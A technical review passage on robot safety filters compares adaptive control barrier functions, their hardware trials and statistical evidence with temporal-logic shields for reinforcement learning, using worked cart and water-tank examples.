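Pan and colleagues answer most of these questions. Their filter learns the residual with a neural network during the run and sets its margin by weighted conformal prediction. In their basic simulation, the robot's controller tries to follow a circle of radius 2 metres, while the filter must keep the robot out of a sphere of radius 3 metres with the same centre. Without the filter, the robot would always be a metre inside the sphere. An unknown force pulls the robot towards the centre, pushes it away, or alternates between the two.

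With the alternating force, ten runs of each filter gave these averages:

| Filter | Time outside the safe set | Average distance from the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| robust, estimates only a bound on the force | 0% | 1.59 m |
| robust adaptive, tuned | 42.5% | 0.28 m |
| neural network, learning online | 0% | 0.36 m |
| neural network, trained beforehand | 0% | 0.16 m |
| neural network, learning online, with the proven bound | 0% | 2.62 m |

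The robust adaptive filter went about 7 centimetres past the limit in a typical run. This does not contradict its guarantee, which assumes that the unknown parameters are constant, because the force alternated. With one obstacle and a constant force, the tuned version stayed safe.

The last row uses the margin that Pan and colleagues derive from errors in predicted states. With this margin, the robot stayed more than a metre further away than it did with the robust filter, so learning brought no benefit in that case. The other two neural-network rows use the simpler margin, calculated from differences between successive states.

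With the simpler margin, the online filter aimed for 60 per cent coverage. It reached between 57 and 67 per cent in six settings, three with a single obstacle and three with several, and never left the safe set, even though it was wrong about the force a third of the time or more. This is probably because its margin is much wider than the coverage figure suggests. The filter allows for the same error D in every equation, including those that merely define velocity, which are exact in this simulation. With both decay rates at 3, the second-order condition multiplies an error in velocity by 6 and an error in acceleration by 1, so the total margin is about seven times what an acceleration error of D requires. As long as the network predicts almost no error in the exact equations, most of this margin is spare. The lack of violations is good evidence for this particular filter, but not for 60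 per cent coverage as a general target.

### A quadrotor in the wind

In the flight tests, the 38-gram quadrotor flew a figure of eight around two obstacles for 150 seconds at a time, while three box fans at one end of the course supplied the wind. The filter had to keep it at least 1 metre from the centre of each obstacle. The reference path lies inside these forbidden circles about 84 per cent of the time, by up to 20 centimetres, so the filter was needed.

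Pan and colleagues raised the coverage target to 90 per cent and flew five trials with each filter. The table gives the averages:

| Filter | Lowest h | Time outside the safe set | Average distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| robust, no wind | 0.07 | 0.00% | 0.13 m |
| robust | 0.02 | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| robust adaptive, features that depend on position | −0.11 | 53.14% | 0.06 m |
| robust adaptive, constant features | −0.14 | 53.01% | 0.06 m |
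| online, first training after 500 samples | −0.23 | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| online, first training after 2,400 samples | −0.01 | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| trained beforehand, stage 1 | −0.03 | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| trained beforehand, stage 2 | −0.05 | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

All four versions of the learning filter left the safe set. The online versions spent about 2.1 and 0.6 seconds of each flight outside it. If h is the squared distance minus 1, as the formula in the simulation suggests, their lowest values of h correspond to about 12 centimetres and half a centimetre past the limit. Pan and colleagues write that the version trained beforehand preserved safety throughout the experiment, but their table shows that it also left the safe set.

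The advantage over the two robust adaptive filters is large enough to be credible after five flights each. The comparison with the plain robust filter is less favourable. That filter was outside the safe set for less than a tenth of a second per flight. The better online version flew 11 centimetres closer to the obstacles on average, but spent about half a second longer outside the safe set. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens when the drone leaves the safe set.

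Waiting for 2,400 samples, about 20 seconds of data, seems to have helped the online filter. More data did not help the filter trained beforehand. In stage 1, its network learned from a 150-second flight with the robust filter, and in stage 2 from another 150 seconds flown with the stage 1 network. The stage 2 network let the drone fly closer to the obstacles, and the drone spent more than three times as long outside the safe set. With five flights and no reported spread between them, this difference could be due to chance.

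Averages can also hide violations. For the plain robust filter, the average of each flight's lowest h is positive, although h was negative 0.06 per cent of the time. At least one flight must therefore have crossed the limit while others stayed clear of it. Listing the lowest h for each flight would have shown this.

### What the 90 per cent refers to

The confidence level applies to the residual at one moment, not to a whole flight. Leaving the safe set for 0.38 per cent of the time is consistent with a 90 per cent target, because that target allows a 10 per cent chance that the interval misses the residual at any given moment.

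If the 90 per cent were the chance that a whole flight stays in the safe set, the data could be used to test it. A filter would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaving the safe set in all five of its flights and a 41 per cent chance of leaving it in at least one. Pan and colleagues report the share of time outside the safe set but not how many flights contributed to it. An average of 0.38 per cent could come from one bad flight or from brief violations in all five.

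The flight table also has no coverage figures. In flight, researchers can check coverage only against noisy measurements. Pan and colleagues smoothed both the measured and the predicted residual with a Kalman filter, which combines noisy readings into a running estimate. When the drone enters a fan's airstream, this smoothing can hide part of a sudden change in force. If it does, the margin calculated from the smoothed errors is too narrow when the force changes fastest.

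The violations could have occurred even with a correct residual, because the drone had to estimate its velocity from motion-capture positions and received new commands only 100 times a second. Dhiman and colleagues simplify their derivation by assuming noiseless measurements of the state and the action, which no flight test provides. A drone can therefore cross the safety boundary because its estimated position or velocity is wrong, even when the filter has correct coverage of the residual.

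### Robots that learn during the run

*Barrier-Certified Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Brushbot Navigation* (Ohnishi, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier hardware trial in which the robot also updated its model during the run. The small robot moves on two brushes shaken by motors. Its motion depends on the state of the brushes and the floor, and no simulator of it existed. The robot started without a model and tried random commands for 300 seconds, updating its model every 0.3 seconds, while a barrier filter was meant to keep it within 1.2 metres of the centre in each direction.

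The robot stayed inside the safe region most of the time, and when it crossed the boundary, it came back before going far. When it got stuck at the boundary, the program forced it to turn inward, even though this broke the barrier condition. Some violations may therefore come from this override rather than from errors in the model, so a count of violations would not measure how well the model was learned.

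Ohnishi and colleagues make weaker theoretical guarantees than most, and their trial fits their theory better. They expect violations when the dynamics change, and they prove that the system returns to the safe set under certain conditions. They allow for model error with a fixed number rather than a learned margin. They also simplified the learning problem by modeling the robot's displacement as a function of only its heading and the motor commands. The published results cover one exploration run, with no comparison run without the filter. The trial is good evidence that online learning can work on a poorly understood machine, but it doesn't provide a violation rate.

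Ohnishi and colleagues tested a sudden change only in simulation. A quadrotor moving up and down had to stay within 3 metres of its starting height, and after 20 seconds the effect of its thrust became five times as strong. Their adaptive model brought the quadrotor back into the safe set. A Gaussian process, which gave old readings as much weight as new ones, recovered much more slowly. A real-world version would be valuable, since none of the wind flights changed the drone's motors or payload mid-flight.

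### Robots that learn between runs or beforehand

The Segway experiments from Aaron Ames's group at Caltech used episodic learning, in which the model changes only between runs. *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) tested this in simulation and on a physical Segway that had to follow a speed profile without exceeding a limit on how fast it tipped. With only the nominal model, the filter let the Segway break the limit, and safety improved after learning. Many trials leave open whether learning made the robot safer, but this one gives evidence that it did, because the robot and task were the same and the filter failed without the learned correction.

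In their Segway experiment, Taylor and colleagues chose a target motion that would have quickly tipped the machine over without a filter. After the learning episodes, they ran the Segway once more with the learned model. The largest disturbance acting on the barrier function h was smaller than before, and h stayed above the lower limit calculated from that disturbance. Because they computed the disturbance from the recorded run, this result confirms the formula but doesn't predict how the next run will go.

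In *Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions*, Csomay-Shanklin, Cosner and colleagues (2021) applied the method to AMBER-3M, a two-legged robot that had to place its feet on stepping stones, and demonstrated it both in simulation and on the robot. This is a harder test than a line on a floor, because missing a stone by a few centimetres may end the walk.

*Episodic Learning with Control Lyapunov Functions for Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) also uses a Segway, but in simulation, and it tests tracking a target motion rather than staying inside a safe set. It is therefore not a hardware safety trial, though it is easy to mistake for one. It repeats the whole learning process ten times, each with 20 experiments, to check that the result doesn't depend on random choices in training. Hardware studies could do the same, since repeating only the final run tests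 a single trained model.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained the residual model in *SHIELD*, a safety filter for humanoid robots, entirely beforehand. The filter changes the speed commands sent to the walking controller. For each of two walking controllers, they recorded about six minutes of walking on a Unitree G1 and trained a generative network on the difference between commanded and actual motion. The network outputs samples of this difference given the last four states and commands, so its predictions can change during a run, but it does not learn from new data.

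The filter requires the expected value of h at the next step to be at least a certain fraction of its present value. This gives an upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps, provided that bounds are known for the variance of h and for its largest one-step deviation from the expected value. Yang and colleagues estimate the variance from recorded data and derive the bound on the deviation from the robot's longest step.

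In 100 simulated trials of 2,000 steps each, with K = 10, the reported violation rate stayed well below the target. But that rate is the share of steps outside the safe set, while the target limits the share of ten-step windows that contain a violation. If every violation lasted a single step, the share of windows would be up to ten times the share of steps. The guarantee also stops being useful within a single 20-second simulated trial, because the trial contains 200 windows and a risk of 0.5 per cent per window adds up to 100 per cent.

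When the real robot walked straight along the planned path, it did not fully avoid the obstacles. With a barrier filter but no learned model, it either hit them or took almost twice as long to reach the goal. With the full system, it got past them. Yang and colleagues define success as passing without contact. Their limit includes a hand-set distance of 0.38 metres around the robot's centre of mass, so the robot could break the limit and still count as successful. In the outdoor tests, a person with a joystick steered the robot towards pedestrians or let it stand still as they approached. These tests show that the system works with the robot's own sensors, but they do not give a failure rate.

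The humanoid in Yang and colleagues' CBF-RL experiments ran without a filter, and the F-16's model did not learn, so neither trial tests an adaptive filter.

Filters based on Gaussian processes (GPs) have the most carefully developed error bounds but are among the least tested on real robots. The 2025 filters of Gutierrez and Hoagg and of Capone and colleagues ran only in simulation. The sparse-GP filter from 2024 ran on a real seven-joint arm, but hardware trials from 2025 or 2026 of a barrier filter with a GP model of the dynamics are hard to find.

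### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a robot completes n independent runs without a violation, and let p be the true probability of a violation in one run. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Any p for which this chance is below 5 per cent is hard to reconcile with the record, so the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n once n is larger than about 20.

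| Runs without a violation | Upper limit on the violation rate per run |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Five perfect flights would therefore be consistent with a filter that fails on almost half of its flights. The fourteen F-16 scenarios give an upper limit of 19 per cent on the failure rate, but only if fourteen different manoeuvres are treated as repetitions of one experiment. To support a claim that 90 per cent of flights are safe, Pan and colleagues would need 29 clean flights of 150 seconds, or about 73 minutes in the air. Showing a violation rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 125 hours, or nearly 200 if one of the flights failed.

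Counting time steps instead of runs makes the record look much better than it is. Five flights at 120 readings a second contain 90,000 steps, so with no failures the formula would give an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 30,000 per step. But steps within a flight share errors, so they are not independent. Obstacle passes are a more sensible unit, and each flight has about twelve. Even these are not independent, because a network that learns the wrong force on one lap may repeat the error on the next.

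A filter that learns online also has to be reset before each run, or the runs don't repeat the same experiment. One ten-minute flight tests the risky first seconds only once, while twenty 30-second flights test them twenty times. Short flights would miss slow drift, so a trial needs long ones too. The engineer also has to fix the settings before counting. If a team changes the decay rate after each failure and then reports the next five flights, all successful, those five can count only if the team had decided in advance to report them whatever happened.

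The lowest h of each run gives more information than whether the run stayed safe. Ten runs that all stay 20 centimetres clear are more reassuring than ten that stay 1 centimetre clear, though both have the same upper limit in the table. If the runs are exchangeable, the chance that the next one comes closer to the safety limit, or goes further past it, than any of the n runs so far is 1 in n + 1, or 1 in 6 after five flights.

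Repeated runs in the same room don't test conditions that are absent from it. The fans always stood in the same place, so the flights don't test how the filter reacts to a gust from the side. If a motor fault occurs in one flight in 1,000, 100 flights will probably miss it. The researchers can cause such events deliberately, for example by dropping a small weight from the drone near an obstacle or by briefly switching off the motion capture. Twenty such tests can reveal a failure that would take months to appear in ordinary flights. These tests measure how often the filter handles the event, but the engineer still has to estimate from other data how often the event occurs in normal use.

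## Choosing between a barrier filter and a temporal-logic shield

Nearly all the robots in those trials had to stay inside a set. Many real rules are about order and time. A robot may have to pass a disinfection station before it enters a ward, or return to its charger every few minutes. A temporal-logic shield can enforce rules like these, working from a finite model and a written specification.

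### How a shield is built

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced shields for reinforcement learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), they explain the construction with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. A learning agent operates the valve and tries to save energy. The shield for this agent takes five steps:

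1. Translate the specification into an automaton, which has a finite number of states and enters an error state when a rule is broken. For the valve rule, its states record the valve's setting and how long it has had that setting.
2. Write a second automaton, the abstraction, that lists everything the environment might do. For the tank, it covers every change in the water level that the flow rates allow.
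3. Combine the two into a game. The shield's side picks an action, and the environment picks any outcome that the abstraction allows. The tank's game has 602 states.
4. Find the winning region, which contains the states from which the shield's side can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. To find it, mark the error state as lost, then mark every state where each action could lead to a lost state, and repeat until nothing changes.
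5. While the machine runs, allow only actions that are certain to lead to another state in the winning region.

Solving the game lets the shield block actions that could cause a violation several seconds later. Suppose the tank holds 98 litres and the valve has to stay open for one more second. Two litres could flow in and none out, bringing the level to 100, so this state is lost. A level of 96 litres with two seconds to go is also lost, so the shield forbids opening the valve at 94 litres. Opening it at 93 is allowed because the level can reach 99 litres at most. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield lets the agent close the valve at 4 litres but not at 3.

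Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the specification and interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far. Both results depend on the abstraction. If the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the game counts this as a win for the shield, so the shield guarantees nothing from then on.

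A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen. The replacement can be any safe action, unless the agent ranks its preferences. A barrier filter has a natural replacement, the nearest permitted action, because its actions are numbers rather than discrete choices such as "open" and "closed".

Probabilistic shields also use information about how likely each outcome is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) uses probabilistic model checking, which computes the chance that a system with random transitions violates its specification. The shield can then block only actions whose risk is too high. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) combines the agent's policy with noisy sensor readings to produce a safer policy, instead of sorting actions into safe and unsafe.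 As with error bounds, a limit on each decision does not limit the risk of a whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) is about shields that do guarantee an overall probability. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model whose next state depends randomly on the present state and action.)

### A rule about order and time

Suppose the cart has a charging area A, where x is at most 0, and a work area B, where x is greater than 0.8. The cart must not enter B before visiting A, and it must return to A at least once every 10 seconds. The push is 0.3 as before, and the motor accepts commands between −0.5 and 0.5.

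A barrier function of x alone cannot express this task. Whether a cart at x = 0.8 may drive on depends on whether it has already visited A. If one cart has visited A and another at the same position has not, a fixed h would have to allow both to enter B or neither.

The engineer can add the missing history to the state. A memory bit records whether the cart has visited A, and a timer τ counts the seconds since it was last there. Until the bit is set, the filter uses h = 0.8 − x. For the deadline, let r be the reverse speed that the cart can be sure of. It can return in time as long as

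h = r(10 − τ) − x

is nonnegative. If the model bounds the push by μ + m, then r = 0.5 − μ − m, and the tightened barrier condition simplifies to

u ≤ α(r(10 − τ) − x) − 0.5.

When h reaches zero, the filter requires full reverse, which the motor can deliver. When the cart enters A, the timer returns to zero and h jumps upwards, so the reset cannot push h below zero. Both parts of the task only set upper limits on u, so they never conflict.

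Learning the push more accurately lets the cart stay away from A longer as well as go farther. If the model's estimate of the push is exact, r is 0.2 and a cart at x = 0.8 can stay there until 6 seconds after it left A. If the upper bound on the push is 0.35, it can stay only until 4.7 seconds. With a bound of 0.45, the cart can never go as far as x = 0.5, so it cannot reach B.

A barrier filter can therefore handle this task, but only because the engineer worked out the set of states from which the cart can still return. This takes one line of algebra for the cart, but it may be the hardest part of the design for a robot with several chargers, doors and deadlines. A shield computes the corresponding set by solving the game.

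Neither tool, as described so far, can enforce "return to A eventually" without a deadline. These shields enforce only safety specifications, whose violations can always be detected in finite time. A cart that has not returned after an hour might still return later, so no finite record can prove a violation. Adding the 10-second limit makes this requirement a safety specification.

### Barriers that change with time

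Signal temporal logic (STL) describes tasks with deadlines for continuous signals. Its main operators are "always", "eventually" and "until", each with a time window. The survey *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) credits Lindemann and Dimarogonas with pioneering the use of CBFs for such tasks.

In *Control Barrier Functions for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, they let the safe set shrink until it lies inside the target. One example asks a robot that starts at (0, 0) to come within 5 units of the point (10, 0) at some time between 5 and 15 seconds. The barrier function is

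b(x, t) = 10 − t/3 − (distance to the point).

The robot starts on the boundary of the safe set, where b = 0. By 15 seconds the set has shrunk to a radius of 5, so a robot still inside it has completed the task. The filter uses the usual condition with the time derivative of b included. The cart's deadline barrier works the same way, except that its clock restarts at each visit.

For several requirements at once, Lindemann and Dimarogonas combine the barrier functions into

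b = −ln Σ exp(−b_i)

which is smooth and never larger than the smallest b_i. If b is nonnegative, every requirement holds. The combination makes the filter more conservative, by an amount that depends on the units. Two barrier functions that both equal 0.5 combine to −0.19, so a cart measured in metres would count as unsafe half a metre from both limits. In centimetres, the same formula costs only 0.7 centimetres. To avoid needless conflicts, the method also removes each b_i when its time window ends.

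The method covers "always", "eventually" and "until", joined by "and", but not "or" or one time operator inside another. It can therefore express "no B until A" but not "return to A within every 10 seconds", which puts "eventually" inside "always" because at every moment the cart must be in A at some point in the next 10 seconds. The engineer can replace this rule with a timetable that requires the cart to be in A at 10, 20, 30 seconds and so on. The timetable satisfies the original rule but forbids some behaviour that the rule allows. For example, a cart that visits A at 4 seconds must be there again at 10 seconds, although the original rule would give it until 14.

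Some simple tasks are also excluded, such as staying at least 15 units from (50, 50) while reaching the neighbourhood of (90, 90). Somewhere on the line through the two points, the pull towards the target and the push away from the obstacle cancel, so the gradient of b is zero and the quadratic program may have no solution. The proof also assumes that the robot can move in every direction and that its actions have no limits. But the computation is light. In a simulation with five robots and 15 state variables, each quadratic program took 5 milliseconds on average. A grid over the same state space with 20 cells per dimension would have about 3 × 10¹⁹ cells.

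Later papers remove some of these restrictions. *Barrier Function-based Collaborative Control of Multiple Robots under Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2021) covers robots that share tasks and influence each other's motion. *Handling Disjunctions in Signal Temporal Logic Based Control Through Nonsmooth Barrier Functions* (Wiltz and Dimarogonas, 2022) allows "or" in specifications by using barrier functions that are not differentiable everywhere. *Control Barrier Functions with Actuation Constraints under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Buyukkocak, Aksaray and Yazıcıoğlu, 2022) handles more of the logic, including nested operators, for a class of systems with actuator limits.

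Das, Choudhury and Jagtap (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, cover every STL formula over a finite time. Before the run, they compute a tube, which is a ball whose centre c(t) and radius r(t) change with time. Every path inside the tube has to satisfy the formula. The barrier function is then

b(x, t) = 1 − ‖x − c(t)‖²/r(t)².

One of their simulated tasks is similar to the cart's. A quadrotor has to visit three places in turn, with 6 to 7 seconds between visits, until 42 seconds have passed, and then reach a goal. It has to avoid a building throughout. Computing the tube took about half a second for two benchmark tasks, whereas planners based on mixed-integer programming or predictive control took 46 to 101 seconds.

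However, the proof guarantees only that the tube always has room inside it, not that the robot can keep up with it. If the tube moves back towards A at 0.5 metres per second, the cart falls behind because it can reverse at only 0.2. Das and colleagues leave limits on the action to future work. The tube also fixes one route before the robot starts, even if the task allows the robot to visit either of two places. This suits a robot that only has to complete the task, but a filter built on the tube would override many proposals that also satisfy the formula.

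Action limits remain a common difficulty. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*, write that existing methods can be too conservative, can become infeasible when action limits are tight, and have trouble with long tasks. They train a neural network to choose the parameters of time-varying high-order barriers, using one score that covers the task, feasibility and the action limits. They tested it only in simulation. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control Under Timed Reach–Avoid Specifications*, instead use a backup strategy and build the time-varying sets at run time from the motion predicted under that strategy.

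### Barriers guided by an automaton

An automaton can also track the task while a barrier filter handles each stage. Srinivasan and Coogan (2019), in *Control of Mobile Robots Using Barrier Functions Under Temporal Logic Specifications*, translate part of linear temporal logic (LTL) into a sequence of quadratic programs and test the method on robots. LTL describes the order of events but not the time between them in seconds, so "within 10 seconds" must be written as a number of steps.

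In *Control Barrier Functions for Abstraction-Free Control Synthesis under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Niu and Clark (2020) start with a Rabin automaton, which accepts or rejects endless behaviour based on which of its states keep recurring. It can therefore express "return to A again and again" without a deadline. They pick one run that satisfies the specification, split it into stages and construct a CBF for each. The cart's stages would be "reach A while staying out of B", then "work", then "return to A", with the last two repeated. The method needs no grid, but its guarantee holds only if the quadratic program has a solution at every time step.

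A run picked in advance can't easily adapt to events that the robot doesn't control. If another robot occupies the charger, the planned stage may be impossible. A game treats such events as moves that the environment can make at any moment. The shield then permits only actions that leave the robot a way to meet its specification, whichever events in the abstraction occur.

### What a shield loses when it divides space into cells

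Oh and colleagues distinguish shields, which engineers synthesise on a finite abstraction of the state space, from safety filters, which work on the original, often continuous, states. The tank needed little abstraction because whole litres were precise enough. For moving machines, the usual method divides the state space into a grid of cells. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, record a possible transition from one cell to another if some state in the first can reach some state in the second within one control period. They then solve the game on the cells.

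This can lose so much information that a simple task looks impossible. Suppose the cart's track is divided into 10-centimetre cells, and the cart chooses a command of −0.5, 0 or 0.5 every tenth of a second. Full reverse moves it back 2 centimetres per step. From the cell between 0.4 and 0.5 metres, it lands between 0.38 and 0.48 metres, either in the next cell or in the same one. The real cart leaves the cell after at most five steps, but the game lets the environment choose "still in the same cell" every time. On this grid, no strategy can guarantee that the cart returns to A from anywhere outside it, so a shield that enforces the 10-second rule would never let the cart leave A.

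If full reverse moves the cart back by at least s in one step and the cells have width w, the game can count only on the whole number of cells in s/w. Cells of 2 centimetres are therefore small enough if the push is known exactly. Suppose instead that it lies between 0.25 and 0.35, so that s is 1.5 centimetres. The guaranteed return speeds are then:

| Cell width | Cells per step | Guaranteed return speed |
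|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 0 | 0 m/s |
| 1.5 cm | 1 | 0.15 m/s |
| 1 cm | 1 | 0.10 m/s |

The 1-centimetre grid does worse than the coarser 1.5-centimetre grid because the extra half cell in each step is lost, so how the grid lines up with the motion can matter more than how fine it is. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) changes the coordinates before dividing the space, and points out that in extreme cases no grid works in the original coordinates but a simple one works in the new ones. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), a tool that computes shields automatically, lets the engineer set a different cell size in each dimension.

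Exact transitions between cells are also hard to compute. The problem is undecidable in general for the systems that Brorholt and colleagues study, so they simulate from a few states in each cell and record where the simulations end. This can miss a dangerous transition. Suppose the program tests a command of 0 in the cart's last 10-centimetre cell, starting only from x = 0.90 and x = 0.95. Both runs stay below 1, so the shield permits the command throughout the cell, but a cart at x = 0.98 would drift to 1.01. Brorholt and colleagues therefore claim only statistical safety, and report that a moderate number of samples was enough in practice.

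Their running example shows why the effort can still be worthwhile. A player must keep a ball bouncing by choosing every tenth of a second whether to hit it. The ball's velocity reverses abruptly at each bounce, and the player has only two actions, so the usual barrier condition on dh/dt does not apply directly. An agent without a shield learned an unsafe strategy even though the penalty for a dead ball was 1,000 times the penalty for a hit.

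A shield that divides space into cells can be less cautious than a barrier filter. With the push known exactly and cells of 2 centimetres, the shield lets a cart at x = 0.9 take a full-speed step forward, because the cart can still reverse before the line. The barrier filter with α = 2 already requires a command of −0.1 there. But none of the shield's available commands cancels the push, so its cart rocks back and forth near the line, while the barrier filter can hold the cart still with −0.3.

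### When the model improves or turns out to be wrong

A barrier filter can use a better model at the next time step, but a shield first has to update the possible transitions and solve the game again. With 1.5-centimetre cells, a timer in tenths of a second and one memory bit, the cart's game has about 13,500 states and takes little time to solve.

A grid with six state variables and 20 cells per dimension has 64 million cells. If there are eight actions and the program simulates four starting values per dimension, or 4,096 starting states per cell, it must run about 2 × 10¹² simulations, which takes 24 days at a million per second on a single processor. But the finished shield needs only one bit per action and cell, or 64 megabytes, and a table lookup is faster than predicting σ with a large Gaussian process. With 12 state variables, the table alone would need about 4,100 terabytes.

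If the new model only removes transitions, the old shield stays valid while the computer solves the new game. The environment then has fewer choices, so the winning region cannot shrink, and the machine can switch to the new shield at any state the old one allowed. If the new model adds transitions, for example because the brakes have worn, the old shield may be unsafe and the machine may already be outside the new winning region. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts a probabilistic shield by learning its model, so shields can adapt too.

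If the engineer underestimates the uncertainty and makes a barrier filter's margin too narrow by e, the system overshoots by at most e/α, provided its actuators are strong enough. There is no such general formula for a shield. Suppose the shield uses 1-centimetre cells and assumes a push of exactly 0.2, when the true push is 0.3. A permitted step forward can then take the cart up to 1 centimetre past the line. That is outside the winning region, so the shield has no permitted action there. If the engineer has programmed full reverse for this case, the cart comes back, and its overshoot is smaller than the 5 centimetres that the same error can cause with a barrier filter and α = 2.

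The tank does worse because an error that is harmless in one step can add up when a machine can't immediately reverse an action. If the true inflow is 3 litres per second, the shield still allows the valve to open at 93 litres, and the three-second rule then keeps it open until the tank holds 102 litres.

| | Adaptive barrier filter | Temporal-logic shield |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | the state stays where h ≥ 0, with the probability of the error bound | the machine obeys the specification, if the abstraction includes everything the environment does |
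| Duration | as long as the error bound holds and a permitted action exists | unlimited for a deterministic shield; often a fixed number of steps for a probabilistic one |
| Needed beforehand | a valid h, a nominal model and assumptions about the residual | a specification and a finite model with every possible transition |
| Effect of a better model | a new margin at the next time step | new transitions and a new solution of the game |
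| Source of conservatism | the margin and the decay rate α | the cells, the worst-case transitions and the short list of actions |
| Cost with more dimensions | finding h and collecting data get harder; the quadratic program stays small | the number of cells grows exponentially; each lookup stays fast |
| Uncertainty too low | an overshoot of at most e/α, if the actuators are strong enough | no general limit; the engineer has to add a fallback |
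| Uncertainty too high | unused space, or no permitted action | a smaller winning region, or an empty one |

### A shield above a barrier filter

The two can also work together, with the shield limiting where the machine may go next and the barrier filter controlling how it moves. The shield then needs only a coarse map. For the cart, this map combines three areas (A, the middle of the track and B), a timer in whole seconds and the memory bit, for at most 66 states.

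The shield relies on the barrier filter to keep the cart out of B until the shield allows entry, and to bring the cart back to A within a known time when the shield commands a return. If the push is at most 0.3, the return from the far end of B takes at most 5 seconds, so the shield can let the cart spend another second in B as long as the timer shows 4 seconds or less. If the upper bound on the push is 0.35, the return can take 6.7 seconds, which the shield rounds up to 7, so it can allow the extra second only if the timer shows 2 seconds or less.

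This division also makes learning easier. The filter adjusts its margin at every time step, but the shield needs a new solution only when the guaranteed return time changes by a whole second. Solving a game with 66 states takes negligible time. The coarse map reduces performance somewhat because the shield treats every position in B as the far end. For example, a cart at x = 0.8 has to leave after 5 seconds, although the timer barrier alone would allow 6.

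The shield's guarantee no longer holds if the filter fails to meet a condition the shield relies on, for example when the filter's quadratic program has no solution or uses slack. The engineer also has to check each switch between barrier functions, because the filter can't keep a cart out of B if the cart is already there, where h is negative.

*Event-Based Signal Temporal Logic Synthesis for Single and Multi-Robot Tasks* (Gundana and Kress-Gazit, 2020) similarly combines automata and CBFs, for tasks that have deadlines and depend on events the robots don't control. Its method builds controllers that satisfy the specification when possible, but it doesn't correct the actions of a separate learning agent. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) comes closer to doing that, and draws on earlier work on sequences of CBFs for mobile robots. Two other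 2026 papers combine the fields but start from barrier methods. *Patching Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions for Temporal Logic Specifications with Bounded Controls* accounts for control limits, and *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* derives safety filters from temporal-logic tasks. It is still hard to find a tested system that places a shield above a barrier filter that learns its dynamics during the run.

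### Which problems suit which tool

A barrier filter is the better choice for a machine with continuous actions, a few limits on its position or speed, and dynamics that the engineer expects to learn or correct while it runs. It is also the only practical choice when many state variables affect safety, provided someone can find a valid h. If the rule includes a single deadline or one event that must come first, a timer or a memory bit is usually enough, and a shield would require a grid but add little benefit.

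A shield suits machines that choose from a short list of actions, such as valves, gears or traffic lights, especially if a decision commits the machine for some time. It also handles sudden jumps in the state and rules with many conditions. Only a few variables should matter for safety, though the machine as a whole can be complicated. The tank's shield, for instance, leaves out the heater's energy use, which the agent has to learn. The engineer also needs a trustworthy limit on what the environment can do in one step, and this limit shouldn't change often.

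A robot that moves between many rooms under rules about order and deadlines has both kinds of problem, so it is a good candidate for combining a barrier filter with a shield. The engineer should first test whether the filter can guarantee its return times with the data available at the start. If the bound on the push were 0.45, the cart would need up to 20 seconds to return from the far end of B, and no shield could let it work there and still meet the 10-second rule.
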